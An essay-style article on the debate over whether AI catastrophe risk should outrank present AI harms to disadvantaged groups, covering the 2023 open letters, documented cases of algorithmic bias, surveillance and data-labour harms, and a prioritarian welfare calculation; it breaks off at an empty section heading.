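# Justice objections to putting AI catastrophe ahead of harms to disadvantaged groups

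## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Justice objections to putting AI catastrophe first come from AI ethics and political philosophy. Proponents argue that AI already harms disadvantaged people through biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour, and that it is unjust to rank these harms below a disaster that may never happen. Opponents reply that a large enough disaster would harm the same people, and everyone else, far more.

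Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two projects. The first is a set of audits of a welfare-fraud algorithm, which scores benefit claimants by how likely they are to be cheating. A high score can trigger an investigation or stop a payment, so the auditors would check how often the algorithm flags honest people and whether it flags some groups more often than others. The second project is research that makes an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. Suppose also that the audits would spare 2,000 families a wrongful cut this year, while the research would lower the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people from 1.00% to 0.99%. That reduction is one in ten thousand, so the research would prevent 1,000 deaths in expectation. But it would have a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of changing nothing, and nobody could ever identify a person it saved, whereas the families spared by the audits are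 identifiable.

### The terms

The disaster in this example is a *tail risk*, a possible outcome of low or unknown probability and extreme harm. Human extinction, loss of control over AI and an engineered pandemic are the usual cases. Many authors instead write *existential risk*, a narrower term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, as Jecker, Atuire and colleagues recount in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). The wrongful benefit cuts are a *diffuse harm*, one spread over many separate events and victims.

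*Welfarism* is the view that outcomes should be ranked only by how well people's lives go in them. Utilitarians are welfarists who add up everyone's well-being with equal weight. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is, so a prioritarian regulator would give more weight to restoring a destitute family's payment than to an equal gain in well-being for a comfortable family.

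*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the main one. People can worry about AI catastrophe without being longtermists, though critics often treat longtermism as the source of all such worry. Someone who cares only about people now alive has reason enough to fear a disaster that would kill them. Jecker and colleagues themselves grant that longtermism, in turn, does not logically commit anyone to thinking in terms of existential risk.

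Two overlapping research communities have formed around these worries. *AI ethics* centres on harms to people and groups from systems already in use. *AI safety* centres on misuse, catastrophe and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who places his own work mostly on the safety side, says the difference is largely one of emphasis. He would drop the common labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many leading experts think the decisive moment may come this decade. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) also objects to these labels, because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and "near-term" can make the people who study them sound short-sighted. It considers "safety" a problematic label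 too, since a biased policing tool is a safety matter for anyone the police stop because of it.

### Three claims that run together

Critics who object to the focus on catastrophe may be asserting any of three things:

1. *Present harms are worse.* Once size and probability are both counted, what AI does to people now outweighs what it might do to everyone later.
2. *Present harms are owed more.* Whatever the totals, the victims of present harms have a claim on those who cause or permit them, and that claim comes first.
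3. *Attention to catastrophe takes resources from present harms.* Money, staff, headlines and legislative time that go to extinction would otherwise have gone to bias, surveillance and labour conditions.

The regulator's choice shows that the worse harm need not be the one to address first. Anyone who accepts the invented figures will find it hard to argue that the wrongful cuts are worse, since a thousand expected deaths outweigh 2,000 lost payments on almost any scale of well-being. The same person can still choose to pay for the audits first, because the state bought the software and took the money from these families, and it has to put that right. Similarly, someone who owes a neighbour money may not send it to a famine appeal instead, even though the famine is worse than the neighbour's loss.

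The claim about resources is factual, and budgets and publication records could in principle settle it, but Häggström regards the question as still open. The claim also decides very little on its own, because moving money towards preventing catastrophe would be right if catastrophe were the graver matter and nobody had a special claim. The moral case against diverting resources therefore depends on one of the other two claims, and readers need to ask which one an author is relying on.

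*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers' resources grow scarcer. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that studies automated decisions, cites the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment-focused safety research as an example of where resources are going.

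The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker states the claim about what is owed in a much purer form. In an interview passage reposted as *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists people whom AI systems already endanger, among them low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the dangers to everyone else don't count "until they matter for that most privileged person". Her objection is about whose danger counts as a reason to act, and it doesn't depend on how many people the systems harm or how probable extinction is. It does assume that people who worry about catastrophe are content to wait before addressing present dangers, so it doesn't apply to a funder who pays for work on both.

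### The two open letters of 2023

The AI ethics and AI safety communities were at odds before they quarrelled in public. In a November 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently gone on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. Häggström reports that Aaronson had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film.

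In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly (reprinted in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous). Over 30,000 people eventually signed it.

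The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. All four rejected the letter within days. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. It attributes the harm to the acts of people and companies that deploy automated systems, and calls for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Mitchell made the point about justice most directly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

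The four researchers who wrote the reply agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, and said they had proposed such measures themselves. In a passage that Fox Business quotes in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds. The letter did ask about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. A second rebuttal, AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, accepts misinformation, safety and effects on labour as real areas of risk but criticises the letter's account of how each would come about. The dispute in March was therefore about what causes these harms and who is responsible for them, as well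 as which harms are real risks.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, released the second letter, a one-sentence statement that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. This time the letter did not mention present harms, and the heads of the companies that build the systems had signed it.

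Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two computer scientists, answered the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and they put a dilemma to the signatories. If existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders who signed should shut their data centres and hand everything to governments. If such a system is some way off and awaits a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, harms that are already happening, and that people can reduce today, deserve more weight. They thought most signatories believed such a system was some way off.

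They also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help is more likely than a rogue AI and will come sooner, so efforts to prevent the same disasters should look first at misuse and the accumulation of power. They added that a society that neglects its current AI problems gives no reason to believe it will handle harder ones later. They wrote that extreme risks belong in the conversation but "should not dominate it".

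### The dispute in 2026

The second half of the dilemma depended on what the people who build AI believe. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of work there and at OpenAI. The Washington Times (2026) reported his warning that these people "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that the fear is "not a marketing stunt". For anyone who shares that belief, the argument of Lazar and his co-authors now supports stopping AI development rather than dealing with present harms first. Coxon's testimony is evidence about what insiders think, and they may be wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, replied the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that extinction by 2030 was a fantasy, that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks, and that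 constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse.

Gebru has been the critics' most prominent voice this autumn. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2020 over a paper on the costs and biases of large language models, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). In September, *WIRED* ran an interview with her under a headline quoting her view that doom talk is "meant to distract us". In an excerpt that Moskovitz (2026) posted on Mastodon, she responds to reports of AI models going rogue by asking, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She argues that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient, and she notes that builders need permits.

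The comparison works well as an argument about responsibility, but it is weaker evidence that the danger is small. Cities require permits for bridges because a collapse kills people, and a safety researcher who fears loss of control can ask Gebru's question about the builder in the same words.

On 1 October she made the political argument in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said tech leaders such as Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves to escape liability under existing law. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. The charge had a recent target in the voluntary safety standards that President Trump and AI executives had signed at the White House two days earlier, an event Goodman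 (2026) notes in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

Other critics were making similar arguments. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, contends that the public is offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption and asked to overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. In November the journalist Gil Duran interviewed Gebru for *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) and asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

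In the same weeks, on 30 September, the Right Livelihood foundation in Stockholm named Gebru one of its four laureates for 2026. The press often calls its prize the "Alternative Nobel". The foundation honoured her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology rooted in justice and lived experience, according to its *2026 Announcement* (2026). ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reports 200 nominations from 72 countries.

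Much of what Gebru said this autumn rests on doubt that the catastrophe is coming. If the risk is negligible, the regulator should spend its money on audits under any moral theory, and no special argument from justice is needed. An objection from justice has to hold even if the risk is real, as Whittaker's does.

### Mixed views

Few of the people in this history fit neatly into either camp. Hinton signed the extinction statement. In a sentence quoted by Häggström, he says that AI's possible replacement of humanity is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Jecker and colleagues argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from marginalised groups, but they end by asking for a wider view that takes existential risk seriously alongside those concerns. Häggström found that calls for the other side to be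 quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that safety researchers seldom complain about ethicists' work. He writes as a partisan of safety, though, and Bristow and colleagues record the ethicists' complaint that safety advocates dismiss their concerns as "pet issues".

Bristow and colleagues describe both stereotypes mainly to challenge them. They find that members of both communities think technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously, and that they support many of the same policies. The two communities disagree partly about facts: safety researchers tend to expect that AI systems beyond human control will eventually be possible, while ethicists tend to put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. The rest of the disagreement is about values. Bristow and colleagues interpret work on alignment as expressing mainly utilitarian values, and work on ethics as expressing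 prioritarian or egalitarian ones. New evidence about the risk could settle the factual disagreement without resolving the one about values.

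## The evidence that present AI harms fall on disadvantaged groups

The evidence on biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour is uneven. Researchers have measured bias in software precisely but have seldom traced what happened to the people it scored. The victims of wrongful arrests and cancelled benefits are known, but there is dispute over how much harm the same officials would have done without the software.

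### Biased decisions

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard test set and 86.2% of another, so a program could do well on either while failing on dark-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. The programs' overall error rates on this set were between 6.3% and 12.1%, but they ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

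In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a system with higher stakes than guessing someone's sex. American hospitals used it to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The researchers compared the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score.

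The software did not use race as an input. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. The score therefore predicted spending about equally well for both groups but badly understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated selecting patients in a way that removed the gap in health between the groups, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

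The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. This is good evidence that the choice of what to predict caused the disparity, and that developers can easily fix such a fault once someone finds it. The study is less informative about the severity of the harm, because it counted illnesses at each score and did not measure how much worse patients became because they missed the extra care. The industry estimates that tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year, but the number harmed must be far smaller.

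Language models brought a form of bias that is harder to notice because it can appear when race is never mentioned. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a linguistics method in which listeners judge speakers after hearing similar content in two dialects. They gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English, including 2,019 tweets paired with standard-English translations. In one experiment, the text was the only evidence in an imaginary trial. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard American English. For imaginary defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with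 standard American English.

The same models described African Americans much more favourably when the researchers asked about them directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings of their answers, produced only favourable adjectives. That training had improved what the models said about the group but had no clear effect on how they judged its dialect. No court relied on these verdicts, so the experiment shows only how a model could do harm if someone used it to decide cases.

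Two years later, between January and March 2026, Törnberg collected more than four million judgments from 19 models from nine organisations for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). In the first experiment he changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as *more* hireable than people with White names, the reverse of what researchers find when they send matched applications to human employers. In the second experiment he changed only the dialect, and all 19 models rated the African American version as less hireable. The share of texts that the models called professional also fell by 77 percentage points on average. For example, a drop of that size would mean that a model that called 90 of 100 standard texts professional would do so for only 13 of them in dialect.

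Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias auditors look for and left a less visible one in place. Anyone can test for the first by comparing "Emily" with "Lakisha", and an employer who tested a hiring tool this way would conclude that it was fair, or even that it favoured minorities. The 77-point gap probably overstates what an ordinary applicant would face, because Törnberg constructed his sentences by applying dialect features systematically, and "professional" is partly a judgment about convention. The drop of about 30 points in hireability is harder to explain this way. Developers have since replaced many of the models he tested.

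The training data may partly explain this. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English accounts for as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because filters meant to improve the data remove it. The problem also predates chatbots. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) recounts earlier work in which software for detecting toxic language flagged African American English more often than equivalent standard English, even after researchers applied the usual corrections.

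In criminal justice the standard example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) summarises ProPublica's 2016 investigation, which found that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. The paper also notes that a mathematical result complicates the charge of bias, because no score can satisfy every common definition of fairness at once. A given score can indicate the same risk of reoffending in both groups even though people in one group who would not reoffend receive high scores more often, so people who agree on the figures can still disagree about whether a program is biased.

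Courts have only begun to consider hiring software. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim that screening tools made by the company Workday discriminated against them because of their age. Derek Mobley, a Black man who brought the case, had also alleged race and disability discrimination. The judge's order did not decide whether the software discriminates.

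Nobody has a reliable count of the people harmed by biased algorithmic decisions. Karthikeyan and Boudourides write that algorithmic bias shapes the lives of millions, which is plausible given how many people these systems score, but they give no figure. For most of those people, the harm would be a missed interview or referral, and few would learn of it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

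The regulator's imaginary welfare-fraud algorithm has a real counterpart in the Netherlands. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high ones. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority pays in advance, works out the correct amount later and reclaims any excess. A criminal group had exploited this arrangement by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses and collecting benefits in their names. Politicians then demanded a harder line on fraud.

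Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that the Dutch tax authority introduced in 2013. The software scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and adjusted its rules based on past cases. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. When a score was high, the authority suspended payments and sent the file for investigation to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

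A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, citing the newspaper *Trouw*, also lists dual nationality and low income as risk indicators. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in May 2018 the authority still held records of dual nationality for over 1.4 million people, four years after it should have deleted them. The regulator treated keeping those records and using nationality in the risk model as separate violations, so 1.4 million is the number of people whose records were kept unlawfully, not the much smaller number who lost their benefits.

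The law and officials determined what happened after an investigation. The authority could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share. This rule hit poor families hardest because they had received the most. If two families each spent €20,000 on childcare, the poorer one would have received €19,200 at the 96% rate and the richer one €6,660 at the 33.3% rate, so a full reclaim would leave the poorer family owing nearly three times as much. Anyone whom officials had labelled a fraudster and who owed more than €3,000 was also automatically marked as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and so lost the right to repay in instalments.

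Families had to pay the whole sum at once, often tens of thousands of euros. According to Amnesty International, the consequences included debt, lost jobs, evictions, mental illness and divorce. By mid-2021 some 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received compensation of €30,000 or more. About 70,000 children had also been granted compensation. People with an immigrant background and people on low incomes were over-represented among the victims.

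The institutions that might have stopped this were slow to act. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of families in 2017. That July the authority told the data protection regulator that it held no data on applicants' dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of the authority's benefits department admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

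The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) told parliament that the tax authority had stopped using the model in July 2020. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

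Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute every loss to it. Parliament had made the repayment rules, and civil servants applied the fraud labels. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave officials an incentive to accuse people. If the authority had picked files at random, the rules would still have ruined families over a missing signature. The model affected which families faced those rules, and it made foreigners more likely to be selected. It also made the accusations harder to contest, because even the officials could not explain the scores. The 42,000 are victims of the whole system, and nobody has established how many of them the software selected.

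Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) documents a second discriminatory algorithm, at DUO, the Dutch agency that administers student grants. The following year the data protection regulator completed an inquiry into another tax database, the Risk Analysis Model, and six similar systems, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025). NL Times reported that in May 2026, six years after the first model went out of use, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

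### Surveillance

Face recognition has produced the clearest individual cases. Police use software that compares a security camera image with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours after such a search wrongly linked him to the theft of watches from a shop. They later arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. In 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

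By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had identified eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, most of them of Black people. That is far below the Dutch figures, but it includes only cases that became public. Police seldom tell defendants that a search took place, and defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation which found that police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped by police and to be searched for in those networks. Unequal error rates and unequal use compound each other. If the software were twice as likely to produce a false match for one group, and police also ran twice as many searches on that group, its members would face four times as many false matches.

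When the software supplies a false lead, an officer still decides whether to arrest someone. In the Williams case, the police had a blurred image and a witness who had only watched the security footage, and an ordinary check of his whereabouts could have cleared him. More accurate software would reduce such errors, but officers would still be tempted to skip the rest of the investigation. Human witnesses also misidentify people, and their mistakes sometimes send people to prison for decades. To estimate fairly how much harm AI adds, researchers would need to compare wrongful arrests with and without the software. No such comparison exists on a national scale.

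Welfare agencies and local police monitor people in less dramatic ways. In Denmark, Amnesty International warned that fraud-detection algorithms exposed welfare recipients to excessive monitoring and discrimination (Fortune, *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground*, 2024). People who live on benefits cannot easily refuse to hand over their data. In the Dutch town of Roermond, a predictive-policing trial used cameras to record the number plate, make and model of passing cars. Amnesty charged that trials of this kind violated privacy, the presumption of innocence and the right to non-discrimination (VICE, 2020). These reports describe the systems and risks well but contain much less about how the monitoring affected particular people, and most of those watched may have suffered no harm beyond the loss of privacy.

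In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that US immigration officers had an app, Mobile Fortify, that uses face recognition to identify people on the street when an officer points a phone at them. An error can put someone in detention, and the people most at risk are those whom officers already choose to stop. Critics of surveillance also fear that a government could use such tools against its opponents, a worry more about power than about error.

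### Labour

AI companies depend on people who label examples for the software to learn from. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could teach ChatGPT to avoid such material. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs. The workers' pay was close to ordinary local wages, as the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour. Some of them said the work had left them mentally scarred.

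The best medical evidence concerns content moderators, and no comparable study covers people who label data for AI. Sama also employed moderators in Nairobi to remove violent and sexual posts from Facebook, and a group of them sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner. A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital examined 144 of the 185 people in one claim and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, with severe or extremely severe symptoms in 81%. The lawyers filed his reports in December 2024. The workers had volunteered for assessment in support of a lawsuit, so the rate is weak evidence of how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

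Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, brought the first case in May 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, allowing the moderators' claims to go to trial. If the workers win, companies that hire such workers through contractors will find it harder to disclaim responsibility for working conditions.

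Counts of data labellers are unreliable. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work, but that includes designers, translators and programmers, and the share who label data is unknown. Much of the labelling goes to countries where wages are low and other jobs are scarce, which is why companies send it there and why many people accept it.

AI's causal role is also different here, because the demand for training data created these jobs, whereas a biased score can only worsen an existing decision. Some of the workers would be poorer without the jobs, so the low pay by itself may still leave them better off. The psychological injuries are harder to defend in this way, because employers could have kept the jobs and reduced the injuries with shorter shifts and proper counselling.

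## Does extra weight for the worse off favour present harms?

Many of the Dutch parents were poor before the tax authority accused them of fraud, and the Kenyans who labelled violent text for OpenAI earned very little. The simplest justice objection starts from the prioritarian view that harms to people this badly off should count for more than equal harms to people who are better off. If the extra weight is large enough, stopping these harms could take priority over preventing a catastrophe, even though the catastrophe would reduce total well-being far more.

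The argument is welfarist, so it does not depend on who caused a harm or who owes a remedy. It also differs from an argument about equality, because prioritarians consider how badly off a person is rather than the gap between that person and others. This makes it the easiest of the justice objections to test, since the test requires only arithmetic.

### The formulas

The calculation needs a numerical measure of how well someone's whole life goes. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends such a measure in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), a book on how to rank policies that change people's chances of dying. For Adler, an early death matters to the ranking only through its effect on people's lifetime well-being. Any other setback, such as poverty or a ruined career, matters just as much if it has the same effect.

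A utilitarian adds up everyone's lifetime well-being, *u*. A prioritarian first applies a function *g* to each person's *u* and then adds up the results. The function always rises, because more well-being is always better, but it is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply. The square root is a mild example. Raising it by one takes 11 more points of well-being for a person at 25 (from 5 to 6), but 17 more for a person at 64 (from 8 to 9).

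Risk complicates this, because a prioritarian can apply *g* at two different stages. *Ex post* prioritarians judge a risky choice by the results people may end up with, so they convert each possible result and then average. *Ex ante* prioritarians judge it by each person's prospects beforehand, so they average first and then convert. With Σ for a sum over all people and E for a probability-weighted average, the formulas are:

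- Utilitarian: Σ E[*u*]
- Ex post prioritarian: Σ E[*g*(*u*)]
- Ex ante prioritarian: Σ *g*(E[*u*])

Each prioritarian formula has an awkward consequence. Suppose everyone is at 25 and a policy would give each person an even chance of 10 or 42. Everyone's expected well-being would rise to 26, so the ex ante formula ranks the policy as an improvement. The ex post formula with the square root gives the policy a score of 4.82, the average of 3.16 and 6.48. Without the policy the score is 5, so this formula ranks the policy as worse even though it improves everyone's prospects. The problem for the ex ante formula arises when, for example, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 64 and which gets 25. Each expects 44.5, so the formula counts neither as badly off, although one is certain to end up at 25. Adler considers the ex post version better justified.

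Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, compared these formulas with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They asked how fast the social total rises as one person's chance of survival rises. If *u* is the person's well-being if they survive and *v* is their well-being if they die, the utilitarian answer is *u* − *v* and the ex post answer is *g*(*u*) − *g*(*v*). The ex ante answer is (*u* − *v*) multiplied by the slope of *g* at the person's expected well-being.

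Prioritarian formulas favour the poor less than the word "priority" suggests. Cost-benefit analysis favours the rich because it values safety by what people would pay for it. Adler objects to this in Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), arguing that protection from lethal risks should not depend on what someone can afford. But the utilitarian formula also favours the rich, because they have more well-being to lose by dying, and a mild prioritarian formula only reduces the bias. If death leaves a person with nothing, the ex post square-root formula assigns a value of 8 to saving someone with a well-being of 64, and 5 to saving someone with a well-being of 25. No other *g* would reverse that order, because *g* always rises with well-being. The ex ante formula can reverse it, but only if *g* flattens out faster than the logarithm. Hammitt and Treich (2022),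 in *Prioritarianism and Fatality Risk Regulation*, likewise found that under some prioritarian formulas the value of reducing a person's risk can fall as income rises, if the aversion to inequality is strong enough.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that half of 8 billion people have a lifetime well-being of 64 and the other half have 25. AI harms lower the lifetime well-being of 100 million people in the worse-off half by one point each. A catastrophe would halve everyone's lifetime well-being, which is roughly what sudden death would do to people midway through their lives. The example counts only people now alive because the loss of future lives is a separate argument.

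The *break-even risk reduction* is the cut in the probability of catastrophe that would do as much good as removing the present AI harms. The higher this figure is, the stronger the objection, because work on catastrophe must reduce the risk by more to match work on present harms.

A utilitarian would count the AI harms as a loss of 100 million points. The catastrophe would be a loss of 178 billion points, with 4 billion people losing 32 points each and the other 4 billion losing 12.5 each. The first loss is 0.056% of the second, so the utilitarian would be indifferent between ending the AI harms and lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.056 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.944%.

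An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root measures each loss by how much it lowers the square root of a person's well-being, then adds up the results. A fall from 25 to 24 lowers the square root by 0.101, so 100 million such falls total 10.1 million. The catastrophe lowers the square root by 2.34 for each better-off person and 1.46 for each worse-off person, for a total of 15.2 billion. The break-even reduction is therefore 0.066%.

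A prioritarian who wants much stronger weights can use *g* = −1/*u*. With this function, a small gain counts about 6.6 times as much for a person at 25 as for a person at 64, compared with 1.6 times for the square root. On the new scale, the AI harms come to about 167,000 and the catastrophe to 222.5 million, so the break-even reduction is 0.075%, only a third higher than the utilitarian figure.

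The ex ante calculation can use slopes because everyone's expected well-being stays close to 64 or 25 as long as the catastrophe is unlikely. Lowering the catastrophe's probability by a small amount *d* raises expected well-being by 32*d* for the better off and 12.5*d* for the worse off. The slope of the square root is 1/16 at 64 and 1/10 at 25, so the total rises by 13 billion times *d*. This equals the 10.1 million from the AI harms when *d* is 0.078%. The same calculation with −1/*u* gives 0.15%, nearly three times the utilitarian figure.

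### Why the weights change so little

The ex post figures barely move because the catastrophe also harms the worse-off half, and it pushes them much lower than the AI harms do. A victim of AI harms falls from 25 to 24. In the catastrophe, the same person falls from 25 to 12.5, and each point lost counts for more than the last. With −1/*u*, the average point they lose in the catastrophe counts almost twice as much as the point lost to AI harms. The better off lose more points in the catastrophe, but these count for less, so the worse-off half would suffer only 28% of the damage in points but 72% of it after weighting.

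Giving even more weight to the worse off weakens the objection. With *g* = −1/*u*² the break-even reduction falls back to 0.062%, and with −1/*u*⁴ it falls to 0.029%, about half the utilitarian figure. Someone who cares almost only about the lowest levels of wellbeing people might reach has strong reason to prevent an event that would reduce billions to those levels.

The example is also unrealistic in a way that favours the objection. Sudden death takes more from a child than from an old person, so a real catastrophe would leave some people with very little lifetime well-being. Suppose that half the people at each level are young and keep a quarter of their lifetime well-being, while the other half are old and keep three quarters. The total loss is still 178 billion points, so the utilitarian figure does not change. But the ex post figure drops from 0.066% to 0.061% with the square root,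 and from 0.075% to 0.045% with −1/*u*. With −1/*u*, priority for the worse off strengthens the case for preventing the catastrophe. This fits Hammitt and Treich's finding that prioritarians put a higher value on protecting the young, relative to the old, than utilitarians do.

The ex ante formula leaves out this effect because it uses people's expected well-being, not how low they would actually end up. A 1% chance of catastrophe lowers the expected well-being of someone at 25 to only 24.9, so their weight hardly changes. But the advantage this formula gives to present harms is limited too. Even a regulator who ignored the better-off half would compare 100 million points with the 50 billion that the worse-off half stands to lose, which gives a break-even reduction of about 0.2%.

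Adler and colleagues also find that the ex ante formula gives more weight to saving people whose risk of dying is already high. It therefore favours victims whom officials can identify over the same number of statistical victims, while the utilitarian and ex post formulas do not. Someone who feels that the regulator should help the known families first, and wants to defend that feeling in welfarist terms, has reason to prefer the ex ante formula. But they must accept that it can overlook people who are certain to end up badly off.

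### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

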